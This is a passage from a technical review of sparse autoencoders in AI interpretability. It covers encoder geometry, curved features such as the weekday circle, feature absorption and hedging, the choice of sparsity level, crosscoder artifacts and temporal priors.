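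Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder, SpaDE, to avoid both restrictions. Each SpaDE latent has a prototype, a learned point in activation space. The encoder computes the squared distance from the activation to each prototype and multiplies it by a negative constant. It then finds the list of non-negative numbers adding up to one that is closest to the results, and uses those numbers as the latents' values. If the squared distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 2 and the constant is −1, the latents take the values 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The number of active latents can vary between inputs.

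| SAE | Where a latent is active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | In wedges that meet at one point | Concepts lie in different directions and have equal numbers of dimensions |
| SpaDE | In a region around its prototype | Distance separates the concepts |

SpaDE gives up linear thresholds, but its decoder still outputs a linear sum of fixed directions. Its designers acknowledge that it also makes its own assumption about distance, and they do not present it as the best SAE for every purpose.

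### Tests on concepts of known shape

To test the claim about flat boundaries, Hindupur and colleagues generated six clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart and alternately 3 units and 1 unit from the origin. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the other five. The three outer clusters form a triangle whose sides pass 1.5 units from the origin. The inner clusters lie inside this triangle, so no line can isolate one of them.

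The researchers trained SAEs with 128 latents on these points and scored the latents by F1, which combines precision (the share of inputs activating a latent that belong to the cluster) with recall (the share of the cluster on which the latent is active). ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached a perfect score of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one.

The geometry also gives an F1 of exactly 0.5. A half-plane that faces an inner cluster and contains all of it also contains the two outer clusters on either side, so recall is 1 and precision is one third. A tilted boundary could leave out one of the neighbours and score about 0.67, but the trained latents scored lower. TopK did poorly on both clusters, although its best latent captured the outer one quite well. SpaDE scored 1 on both.

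All four types reached similar reconstruction errors when many latents were active, so those errors could not have shown which types had failed to isolate the inner cluster. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, states that a latent "will never activate" for a concept outside the bounds set by its encoder. The experiment supports a weaker claim, since ReLU latents were active on the inner cluster as well as on its neighbours.

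Several latents together can isolate concepts that a single latent cannot. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give exact conditions in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, a theoretical and experimental study of SAEs. Their conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, which in a plane is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A single ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if the hull of the concept's examples does not meet the hull of all other examples. A group of latents that must all be active at once can isolate the concept as long as its hull contains no other examples.

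In the bracket example, one latent can be active when the strength is above 0.5, and another when it is below 1.5. Neither is specific to one open bracket, but the two are active together only when exactly one bracket is open. The concept "an even number of open brackets" has strengths 0 and 2. Its hull includes 1, so no group of ReLU latents can isolate it by being active together.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the cluster test with combinations of latents. For a cluster surrounded by others, F1 rose from 0.405 with one ReLU latent to 0.887 with seven, and from 0.441 with one TopK latent to 0.958 with three. They also tested ten image classes and five Yelp star ratings. For 13 of these 15 concepts, the best ReLU result needed more than one latent. Across both types of SAE, however, a single TopK latent gave the best result for 12 of the 15, probably because competing latents give its receptive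 field extra boundaries.

Zhang and colleagues' results imply that Hindupur and colleagues found a limit on what single latents can express. A ReLU dictionary may well contain the information needed to pick out an inner cluster. But Zhang and colleagues used concept labels to decide which latents to combine, and a researcher who does not yet know the concept has no such labels.

### Concepts with different numbers of dimensions

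To test the assumption of equal dimensions, Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, with about the same total variance in each. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once K exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. K = 8 was enough for the 6-dimensional cluster but far too small for the others. Raising K to suit the 126-dimensional cluster would make the SAE use far more latents than it needs on the 6-dimensional one.

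ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE used more latents for the larger clusters and stayed within the 20% error limit for nearly all of them. At one setting, SpaDE's number of active latents almost matched each cluster's true dimension. ReLU did well on this test after failing on the inner clusters. TopK, by contrast, can in theory handle some concepts that a flat boundary cannot isolate, but it cannot adjust the number of latents.

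The team then trained small two-layer transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar and treated the parts of speech as the concepts to find. The activations formed a cluster for each part of speech, and these clusters differed in dimension. TopK again needed a different K for each part of speech. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower F1 scores, which peaked at a different level of sparsity for each part of speech, so no single setting suited them all. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 score of 1.

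The experiment on the image encoder DINOv2 used ten classes of photographs and SAEs with 200 latents. SpaDE had the most class-specific latents throughout and scored 1 for four classes: tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. Other SpaDE latents responded to parts of objects, such as a dog's snout or the windows of a church.

The tests on real networks are less conclusive than those on artificial clusters, where the researcher knows the right answer because they generated the clusters. With photographs, F1 measures agreement with class labels, but a network may organise its activations in some other useful way. A latent for "ear" that responds to several kinds of animal would score badly, even if the network has such a feature.

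Hindupur and colleagues also studied only mutually exclusive concepts, such as nouns and verbs. A token in a language model usually has many features at once, and adding directions is a natural way to represent such combinations. SpaDE, whose latents respond to nearby points, might need a separate prototype for each common combination. SpaDE's results show that the choice of encoder matters, but not that distance is the right assumption for language models.

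### Seven days on a circle

A curve more directly challenges the idea that each feature has its own direction. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius one, about 51 degrees apart, and each day has a latent whose encoder vector has length one and points at that day. A latent's score is the cosine of the angle between the activation and its encoder vector, which is 1 for its own day, about 0.62 for the days before and after, and below zero for the rest. Any threshold between 0.62 and 1 makes each latent active on exactly one day. With suitable scaling, that latent alone reconstructs the day's activation perfectly.

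A smaller dictionary of four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, can also express every point on the circle by its coordinates. But if one day lies on an axis, the other six each need two active latents, and the average L1 penalty rises from 1 to 1.27. If the dictionary has room, the SAE's loss therefore favours seven separate entries, one for each day. No latent corresponds to the circle, and only the angles between the dictionary's directions preserve the order of the days.

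The threshold also matters for points between two days. A point midway between Monday and Tuesday scores 0.90 for both. With a threshold of 0.8, both latents are active, and their sum points in the right direction. With a threshold of 0.95, neither is active, and the reconstruction contains no day.

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find circles like this in real language models in 2024. They reasoned that if the loss favours many latents for one circle, those latents should have similar directions. In the example, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so linking similar directions would put all seven in one cluster. They grouped the latents of existing GPT-2 SAEs into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results. In three of the plots, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around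 a circle. SAEs for Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also gave circles for days and months.

Engels and colleagues also defined what it means for a feature to need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are their example of parts that can vary independently. Dog breeds are an example of parts that never occur together, if each breed has its own axis. A full circle can't be split into independent parts, because each coordinate limits the other whichever way the axes point. Real features meet these conditions only to some degree, so Engels and colleagues turned the conditions into scores. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000.

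To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 has the same circles but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so finding a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

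### Whether anything lies between the days

A circle of seven points could be a continuous ring on which only seven places have names, or it could be seven separate states arranged in a circle. A list of seven latents would leave out much more if the circle were a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues saw that the days of the week formed tight groups with nothing between them. But when they added "very early" or "very late" to a day, Mistral's activation moved towards the previous or next day, as it would if the ring represented continuous time.

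Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the continuous reading on three models and found little support for it. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the seven days and moved activations in an early layer along it at a steady pace. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The change was smoother when they intervened close to the output, which they think may explain why other researchers had seen smooth changes.

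They reproduced the shifts that Engels and colleagues found, but the shifts were small. Naming an hour moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had a similar effect. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day mostly along another direction.

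Sentences that were uncertain about the day also left the gaps between days on the circle empty. When a sentence said that a flight left "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved from one day straight towards the centre, rather than around the circle towards the other day. When the two days were equally likely, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty.

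Gupta and colleagues' findings favor SAEs in one respect, because a spoke is a direction with a varying strength, which a latent can express. But the latent's threshold still has to be right. In the example, if uncertainty lowers Monday's score from 1 to 0.75, only a threshold between 0.62 and 0.75 keeps Monday's latent active without also activating it for Tuesday at full strength.

Their result may not extend to other curved features, because the days of the week are already a discrete set. They suggest testing a concept that varies continuously, such as colour. They also found that the model's preference for weekday words accounts for only part of the staircase. Even if nothing lies between Monday and Tuesday, the seven states can still have an order, and a list of seven latents omits the arrangement that Engels and colleagues found models using for arithmetic.

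### Putting the pieces back together

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a curve is still there when the dictionary splits it up, and that a researcher can recover it by grouping latents afterwards. Engels and colleagues offer the best evidence for this. In layer 8 of Mistral, they fitted a circle in a plane they had found by clustering SAE latents. For the weekday task, changing the day in that plane worked nearly as well as changing it in a plane found directly from the activations. When they used the two layer 8 planes to intervene in layer 6, the SAE plane still worked, but the plane found from activations had almost no effect.

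But the grouping needed human help. Engels and colleagues first recognised the circles by looking at plots, and they used the names of the days to fit the circle. Their scores narrowed the search, but eight other clusters still ranked above the days of the week.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* looks at how SAEs divide curved features in general. A manifold, here, is a curve or curved surface along which a concept varies. The paper treats an activation as a sum of points, each from a different manifold. If every manifold is a ray, this is the linear representation hypothesis again, so the hypothesis becomes a special case. An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways:

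- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the flat space that contains the manifold, as the four latents for right, left, up and down did for the circle.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, as the seven weekday latents did.
- **Dilution:** many latents with overlapping stretches are active together, and no small group accounts for the whole.

The researchers did not find capture, which would be the easiest to interpret, in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE on one layer and measured how much of each manifold a limited number of latents could reconstruct. All five needed many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, which suggests dilution. In the manifold for years, some latents responded to the last digit and so activated once a decade, while others carried information about the decade.

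The shape of the pieces depended on the encoder. When the team mapped which latent was most active around the weekday circle, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, and SAEs with an L1 penalty divided it with flat boundaries. Hindupur and colleagues' analysis predicts both patterns. A researcher who looked at a single latent could easily mistake such a boundary for a property of the model.

Curved features may also explain some of the disagreement between seeds. If activations fill a circle evenly, latents that divide it into equal arcs would work just as well rotated by ten degrees.

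To reassemble manifolds from their latents, the team compared five ways of measuring whether two latents belong to the same manifold. The similarity of their dictionary directions, which Engels and colleagues had relied on, did poorly. The team got better results by measuring how often one latent was active when the other was, and by using an Ising model, a statistical tool from physics that estimates how strongly two latents tend to be active together or apart after accounting for all the others. A tendency to be active apart is also informative, because latents that cover different parts of a circle are rarely active together. But this comparison covered only three manifolds, with three latents for each.

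The Ising method recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political leaning without labels. It also found one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Grouping latents afterwards succeeded in these cases, but the researchers call this kind of recovery "unreliable" because many latents respond to a mixture of things. They recommend it only until someone develops a method that looks for manifolds directly.

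Researchers do not yet know how common curved features are. Engels and colleagues searched for them without choosing concepts in advance, found only a few they could interpret, and said they did not know why there were not more. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls manifolds ubiquitous, but its main examples are concepts chosen because they vary continuously, such as age and temperature. These examples show that a model can represent many concepts along curves, but not what share of its features are curved.

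### The strong feature hypothesis

Even if SAEs could handle every curve, a complete list of features might not explain a network. This objection targets a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. Under the weak version, networks represent many features as directions, while under the strong version they represent everything this way. The strong feature hypothesis is the further claim that each direction has a meaning a person can understand without reference to the rest of the network. If all this were true, a long enough list of features would describe everything the network computes. Few researchers defend the hypothesis in these words, but the hope of making a model safe by listing all its features depends on something close to it.

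Some directions may have meaning only within a computation. For example, a program that repeats a step five times needs a counter. If a network kept such a counter along a single direction, it would fit the linear representation hypothesis. But a researcher who tried to interpret the direction from the texts that activate it might see no pattern, because the counter does not correspond to any property of the text.

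A deeper problem is that a system's behavior can reflect knowledge that isn't stored anywhere in particular. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, such as a number in a spreadsheet cell, from tacit ones, which exist only in how a system behaves. Suppose a chess program ranks one move above another after searching thousands of possible continuations. It may have no internal variable for the reason, because the ranking comes from the search as a whole. Some knowledge probably has to be tacit, because a system that had to look up an explicit rule for everything it did would also need rules for using those rules, and so on without end.

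The same reasoning applies to features that an SAE does find. A latent that responds to Arabic text is evidence that the network distinguishes Arabic from other languages, but not of how it does so. The network might detect only the letters, or it might also be sensitive to grammar. A researcher would have to study the computation that leads to the latent to find out.

Goals are the worrying case for safety. Bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce without having any internal symbol for reproduction. If a language model similarly pursued a goal through many separate habits, a search of its features might find nothing that corresponds to the goal.

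This argument shows that the strong feature hypothesis could fail, but not that it does in any important case. Finding a chess-style search inside a language model's weights would be surprising, and nobody has measured how much of these models' knowledge is tacit. The argument also doesn't count against the weak version, which has good support. Engels and colleagues dispute the claim that all features are one-dimensional, but accept that many are. They cite studies that found single directions for the truth of a statement, the longitude and latitude of a place, and the state of an Othello board. SAEs can be useful for finding such features even if the strong hypothesis is false.

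The strong hypothesis is difficult to test because its supporters can adjust what counts as a feature. The weekday circle is evidence against the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not against a version that allows features to occupy planes or curves. A clearer counterexample would be a mechanism that has an obvious function in the network but that researchers cannot usefully describe using any agreed kind of feature. Training an SAE is unlikely to reveal one, because anything that does not fit may end up in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

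## What kinds of feature does the sparsity penalty favour?

Even if the linear picture is correct, and every feature in a network is a single direction that adds to the others, an SAE can still learn the wrong directions. Researchers want latents that a person can understand, but nobody knows how to write that as a formula. Instead, they train for latents that are rarely active, hoping that the network's own features are rarely active too.

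The sparsity penalty works well when features occur independently of one another, but many concepts don't. Every lion is an animal, and the word "lion" always starts with L. For pairs like these, the dictionary with the lowest loss differs from the dictionary of true features.

### Why the "L" latent misses "lion"

Suppose a language model has one feature for "starts with L" and another for the word "lion". Their directions, u and v, are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The second never occurs without the first, so the activation is u for most words that start with L and u + v for "lion".

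The obvious dictionary contains u and v. An alternative dictionary replaces v with (u + v)/√2, the unit vector halfway between u and v.

| Input | Latents with u and v | L1 penalty | Latents with u and the merged direction | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with L | "L" at 1 | 1 | "L" at 1 | 1 |
| "lion" | "L" at 1, "lion" at 1 | 2 | "lion" at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries have two entries and reconstruct every input perfectly, but the merged version has the lower penalty. The encoder can easily implement the merged version. If the "L" latent's encoder vector is u − v, its score is 1 for ordinary L-words and 1 − 1 = 0 for "lion". The "L" latent therefore looks like a detector for words starting with L but doesn't activate on "lion".

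Training can also reach the merged dictionary gradually, because every small step towards merging lowers the loss. If the second direction contains an amount δ of u for each unit of v, the penalty for "lion" is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 when δ is 0 to 1.41 when δ is 1. Merging also helps a TopK SAE, because it frees one of the K places for another latent that can reduce the reconstruction error.

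Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) named this effect feature absorption because the specific latent absorbs the general one's direction. They first produced it with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the specific one) could occur only alongside another (the general one), the general latent switched off whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's direction became a sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still learned the two unrelated features correctly.

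They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. They tested first letters because the right answer is known for every token. One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A latent for variants of "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as high. It therefore contributed about as much of the "S" direction as the main latent normally did.

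To check that the model used this contribution, the team removed the "short" latent and measured how much the model's preference for the letter S fell. It fell far more than when they removed any other latent. When they took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent first, removing the rest had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it counts only cases where the general latents are completely off and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. First letters may be unusual because every word has one and a word's spelling never changes. The rate could be quite different for concepts such as tone or topic.

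Absorption can also be partial. If a feature's strength varies, a single merged latent cannot adjust the general and specific parts separately, so the general latent stays weakly active to make up the difference. In one artificial example, the general latent's value fell from 1 to 0.22 when the specific feature was present. In another, where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, it fell only to 0.67.

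Absorption can mislead people because they usually interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and those inputs don't show the exceptions. If a latent appeared to track deception, a monitor that relied on it could miss the cases that had a more specific latent of their own. The SAE does still reconstruct the activation, and the "lion" latent still carries the information about the letter. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might even use the mismatch between encoder and decoder to recover hierarchies.

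### Which features can survive training

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that absorption follows from the L1 objective itself, rather than from quirks of a few training methods. Dorrell leaves out the encoder and asks what a dictionary must look like if no small change to it would lower the loss.

One of the resulting conditions applies to pairs of latents, such as those for "dog" and "labrador", with an angle θ between their directions. If the labrador latent's values are shifted and scaled to have a mean of 0 and a minimum of −1, then −cos θ must lie within the range of these values on inputs where the dog latent is off.

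If the two latents are active independently, that range is wide and the condition is easy to meet. But a labrador is always a dog, so when "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, and the range shrinks to the single value −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents must point in the same direction and are therefore one latent. A latent that is active only when another is active cannot be part of an optimal dictionary, whatever the network represents.

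A feature passes the test easily if its presence or absence leaves the other features free to take their full range of values. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", also pass easily, particularly if most inputs belong to none of them. Absorption converts a hierarchy into exclusive categories, which in the L example are "lion" and "starts with L but isn't lion".

The objective also affects how an SAE represents something that is active most of the time. Sun and colleagues found latents in Gemma 2 SAEs that were active on 10–50% of inputs and came in pairs with opposite directions. Dorrell later showed that, for a single varying quantity and a weak penalty, the optimal SAE uses one latent if the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of all inputs. Otherwise it uses two opposite latents, one for values above the middle and one for values below.

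Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on a public SAE for GPT-2. About 3,700 latents were active often enough to test, and none of their roughly 14 million pairs violated the condition on the kind of text the SAE had learned from. This fits the theory, and it means that researchers cannot infer much from the absence of parent-and-child pairs in a dictionary. GPT-2 may well have such pairs of features, but training an SAE would tend to remove them. The theory's conditions are necessary for an optimum but do not guarantee one, and they cover plain L1 dictionary learning, without the restrictions that a particular encoder adds.

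### When there are too few latents

Dorrell also shows that if a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" latent will include some of the labrador direction. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this effect in *Feature Hedging* and call it hedging. Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error and happens when the dictionary is too small.

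An SAE with a single latent can have a lower reconstruction error when the latent mixes two features than when it matches one of them. Suppose that u and v are features, and that 30% of activations are u, 10% are u + v, and the rest are zero. A latent that points along u reconstructs the first kind perfectly but misses v in the second, for an average squared error of 0.1. If the latent tilts about 17 degrees towards v, it does slightly worse on the first kind but much better on the second, and the average error falls to about 0.07.

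In the team's experiments, a stronger L1 penalty did not prevent this, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as the pure one. Hedging also occurred when one feature merely made the other more or less likely. When the correlation was positive, the latent included a positive component of the missing feature, although a strong enough penalty could prevent this. When the correlation was negative, the latent included a negative component, and a stronger penalty made no difference. An SAE with two latents learned both correlated features correctly.

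To test for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, trained it further, and measured whether the old latents' directions had lost some of their component along the new ones. As a control, they continued training the SAE without the extra latents. In one case, the new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute used in such links, and had apparently been partly representing the missing feature. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

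Changing the dictionary size does not solve the problem, because larger dictionaries worsen absorption and smaller ones worsen hedging.

### Is there a correct number of active latents?

A dictionary can have enough latents and still be allowed to use too few at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0, the number of latents used per activation, has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. Researchers usually treat L0 as a matter of preference, trading a simpler description of each activation against a more accurate reconstruction.

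Their first experiment used five artificial features at right angles, each present 40% of the time, so two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. The researchers used BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, so L0 can be a fraction. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features.

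They then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. The SAE moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature. When the researchers made the correlations negative, these latents took on a negative amount of it instead. When there was no correlation, they took on none of it. This is a concern for language models because nearly every pair of concepts is at least slightly correlated. A latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature because the two rarely appear together.

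The second experiment had 50 features with random correlations and an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned them exactly. One with an L0 of 18 learned many of them correctly but mixed others. With an L0 of 5, the mixing affected every latent.

To find out why, the researchers built an SAE from the 50 true directions and allowed it the same L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE with the wrong directions scored 2.73. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and here such a plot would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

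Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that the problem is general. Their simplest case has two features and two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. In their numerical example, the first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The correct dictionary misses the second feature whenever both are present, for an average error of 0.4. Turning the first latent towards a blend of 0.6 parts of its own feature and 0.4 parts of the other reduces the error to about 0.154. (An SAE could do even better here by keeping the first latent pure and pointing the second at the sum of both features. The error would then be zero, and the result would be absorption.)

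A second theorem covers any number of features. If some inputs contain more active features than the SAE can represent at once, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so some small change to it reduces that error. This explains why the five-feature SAE moved away from the correct solution even though it started there.

The theorem assumes features at right angles, an encoder and decoder that share the same directions, and no bias. Under these assumptions, feature strengths are never negative, so the error always falls when a latent takes on a positive amount of a missing feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also use the theorem to explain negative mixing, but that probably comes from the bias in the SAEs they trained. A bias can supply a feature's average strength, leaving the latents to correct only for inputs where the feature is more or less likely than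 usual. In the hedging experiments, the bias learned the average of a feature that had no latent.

In practice, researchers must find the right L0 without knowing the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary directions. If many latents include part of the same feature, their directions become more alike, so this average should be lowest when the latents mix features least. With the 50 artificial features, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

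They tested the measure on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 32,768 latents. Similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 of about 200 also did best on a set of more than 100 classification tasks in which a probe could use only a few latents, though this check needs labelled concepts. In layer 12, similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250–300 for JumpReLU. Most public SAEs with a reported L0 have fewer than 100 active latents, so they are too sparse by this standard.

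There is strong evidence that a low L0 causes mixing, but weaker evidence that 200 is the right value. In layer 5, the similarity curve was almost flat over a wide range above 200, and the researchers say that the measure is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one. A single best value may not exist, since at an L0 of 750 some latents in layer 12 seemed to have become purer and others more mixed.

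The best L0 also seems to depend on the purpose. In the 2024 absorption study, individual latents matched first letters best at an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of the same model and 50–100 in the second half. That study used different SAEs and judged one latent at a time. Its results varied from letter to letter, so the paper cautions against inferring a single best L0 from them.

Finally, the similarity measure assumes that the network's own features are close to perpendicular. It still worked roughly as intended when the researchers put the 50 artificial features into 40 dimensions, which forces small random overlaps. But if a network systematically stores related concepts in similar directions, as language models seem to do with neighbouring weekdays, the correct dictionary will also contain similar directions, and an incorrect one may have a lower average similarity.

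### Shared concepts that look new

The choice of penalty can also affect a comparison between two models. Researchers can train a crosscoder on a base language model and its chat version to learn what chat training added. Each latent has a direction in both models, and if its direction in the base model has shrunk to zero, chat training seems to have created the concept it represents.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that this conclusion is often wrong. In the standard crosscoder, the L1 penalty for a latent is its value multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two directions. This penalty can make a shared concept look new in two ways.

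The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the latent's value is fixed at 1. Training sets each direction's length a to minimise (s − a)² + λa, where s is the concept's strength in that model. The best length is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.3, the chat direction has a length of 0.85 and the base direction has a length of zero, even though the base model has the concept.

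The second is a tie between two descriptions of a concept that both models have at strength 1. One description uses a single shared latent with two directions of length one, for a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The other uses one latent for the chat model and another for the base model, each with a penalty of 1, so the total is also 2. The penalty therefore does not distinguish one shared concept from two concepts that each belong to one model. A limit on the number of active latents does, because the second description uses two latents instead of one.

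To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each latent that seemed to belong only to the chat model and calculated the strength at which it best explained the base model's activations. They divided this by the same figure for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They could tell which of the two errors had occurred by computing separate ratios for the parts of the activations that the crosscoder did and did not reconstruct.

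In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that appeared specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0 had fewer such latents, and most of them passed.

The researchers then tested which latents mattered for behaviour. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, passed the results through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap between the output and the chat model's own. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they ranked the 3,176 latents that looked most specific to the chat model by the relative lengths of their two directions. The top half closed 50% of the gap on the first few tokens of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. The same ranking did not help identify which latents mattered in the L1 crosscoder.

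But when the researchers used all the latents, both crosscoders closed the same share of the gap, 78% on those early tokens and 59% over whole responses. The L1 crosscoder captured as much of the difference between the models as the other, but attributed it to the wrong latents. A check of overall accuracy would not reveal this error.

Minder and colleagues point out that even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder cannot show whether chat training created a concept or only changed when the model uses an existing one. Their main results come from the middle layer of a small model, although they saw similar effects in chat models from the Llama 3 family. BatchTopK SAEs also had a worse hedging problem than L1 SAEs in the 2025 experiments.

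### Treating every token alike

An SAE processes each token separately, and its training adds up the sparsity penalties for all the tokens. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that this amounts to an assumption about how concepts are spread through a text.

They interpret the loss in terms of probability. Finding the most probable explanation of some data means minimising the sum of two terms, one for how badly the explanation fits and one for how unlikely it was before anyone saw the data. The reconstruction error corresponds to the first term and the sparsity penalty to the second. With an L1 penalty, the prior probability of the latents z on one token is proportional to exp(−λ‖z‖₁), where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their values. Because the penalty is summed across tokens, the prior probabilities multiply, as they do for independent events. Under the SAE's prior, the concepts on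 one token are therefore independent of those on the token before, and their expected number is the same at the start of a text as at the end.

Neither is true of language. A story about Harry Potter is still about Harry Potter in the next sentence, and a model has more to keep track of after ten paragraphs than after ten words. Lubana and colleagues measured both effects in two language models. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily with position in the text, and the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in the current activation. Neither pattern was as strong in artificial data whose statistics stayed constant over time.

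They also proved that if activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents, an accurate SAE must sometimes switch to a different set of latents between two very similar activations. A gradual change over a conversation could then look like a series of unrelated latents turning on and off.

However, a false prior does not always lead to a false result. The reconstruction error can outweigh the prior, so an SAE with an L1 penalty can still use more latents late in a text if the activations there require them. The assumption is much stricter in a TopK SAE, which uses exactly K latents on every token. BatchTopK is in between, because it fixes only the average number per token.

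Lubana and colleagues propose a different method, Temporal Feature Analysis. It first predicts as much of the current activation as it can from earlier tokens, then describes only the remainder with sparse latents. They report that the predictable part tracks the events in a story and handles garden-path sentences, such as "the old man the boats", which readers tend to misparse. The method still has a prior, namely that the new information on each token is sparse and unrelated to the new information on other tokens. This is more plausible than assuming the same of the whole activation. But the method also assumes that new information and information carried over from the context lie in perpendicular directions, and there is no obvious reason for a model to separate them that way.

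### What the remedies assume

Most proposed remedies for absorption build a hierarchy into the SAE. The best known is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its dictionary contains a series of nested smaller dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. If "starts with L" is in a small inner dictionary and "lion" is not, the "L" latent can't switch off for "lion", because nothing else in that dictionary would supply its direction.

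But Chanin and colleagues found that each inner dictionary is prone to hedging, because it is in effect a small SAE. Hedging adds some of the "lion" direction to the "L" latent's encoder, and absorption subtracts it, so they tried to make the two cancel by adjusting how much each level counts in the loss. With four artificial features, this gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both the ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka version on several benchmarks, but not all. They do not expect one setting to suit every feature. The method also relies on general concepts being common enough to appear in the inner dictionaries, whose sizes the researcher chooses.

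Other designs arrange latents in explicit trees, but concepts don't always form a tree. "Lion", for example, belongs under both "animal" and "starts with L". *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes learning graphs of mixed shapes instead. A structured dictionary can represent hierarchies that the ordinary penalty would remove, but if its designer fixed the structure in advance, finding that structure in the results is weak evidence that the network has it.

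Another approach is to choose the number of active latents separately for each input. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* describes an SAE that activates latents for each input until their combined length is close to that of the activation. This avoids a fixed K, so the number of latents can grow as a text becomes more complex. The method assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular, because otherwise the number of features in a sum can't be inferred from its length. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, it also tends to use far more latents than most researchers consider practical.

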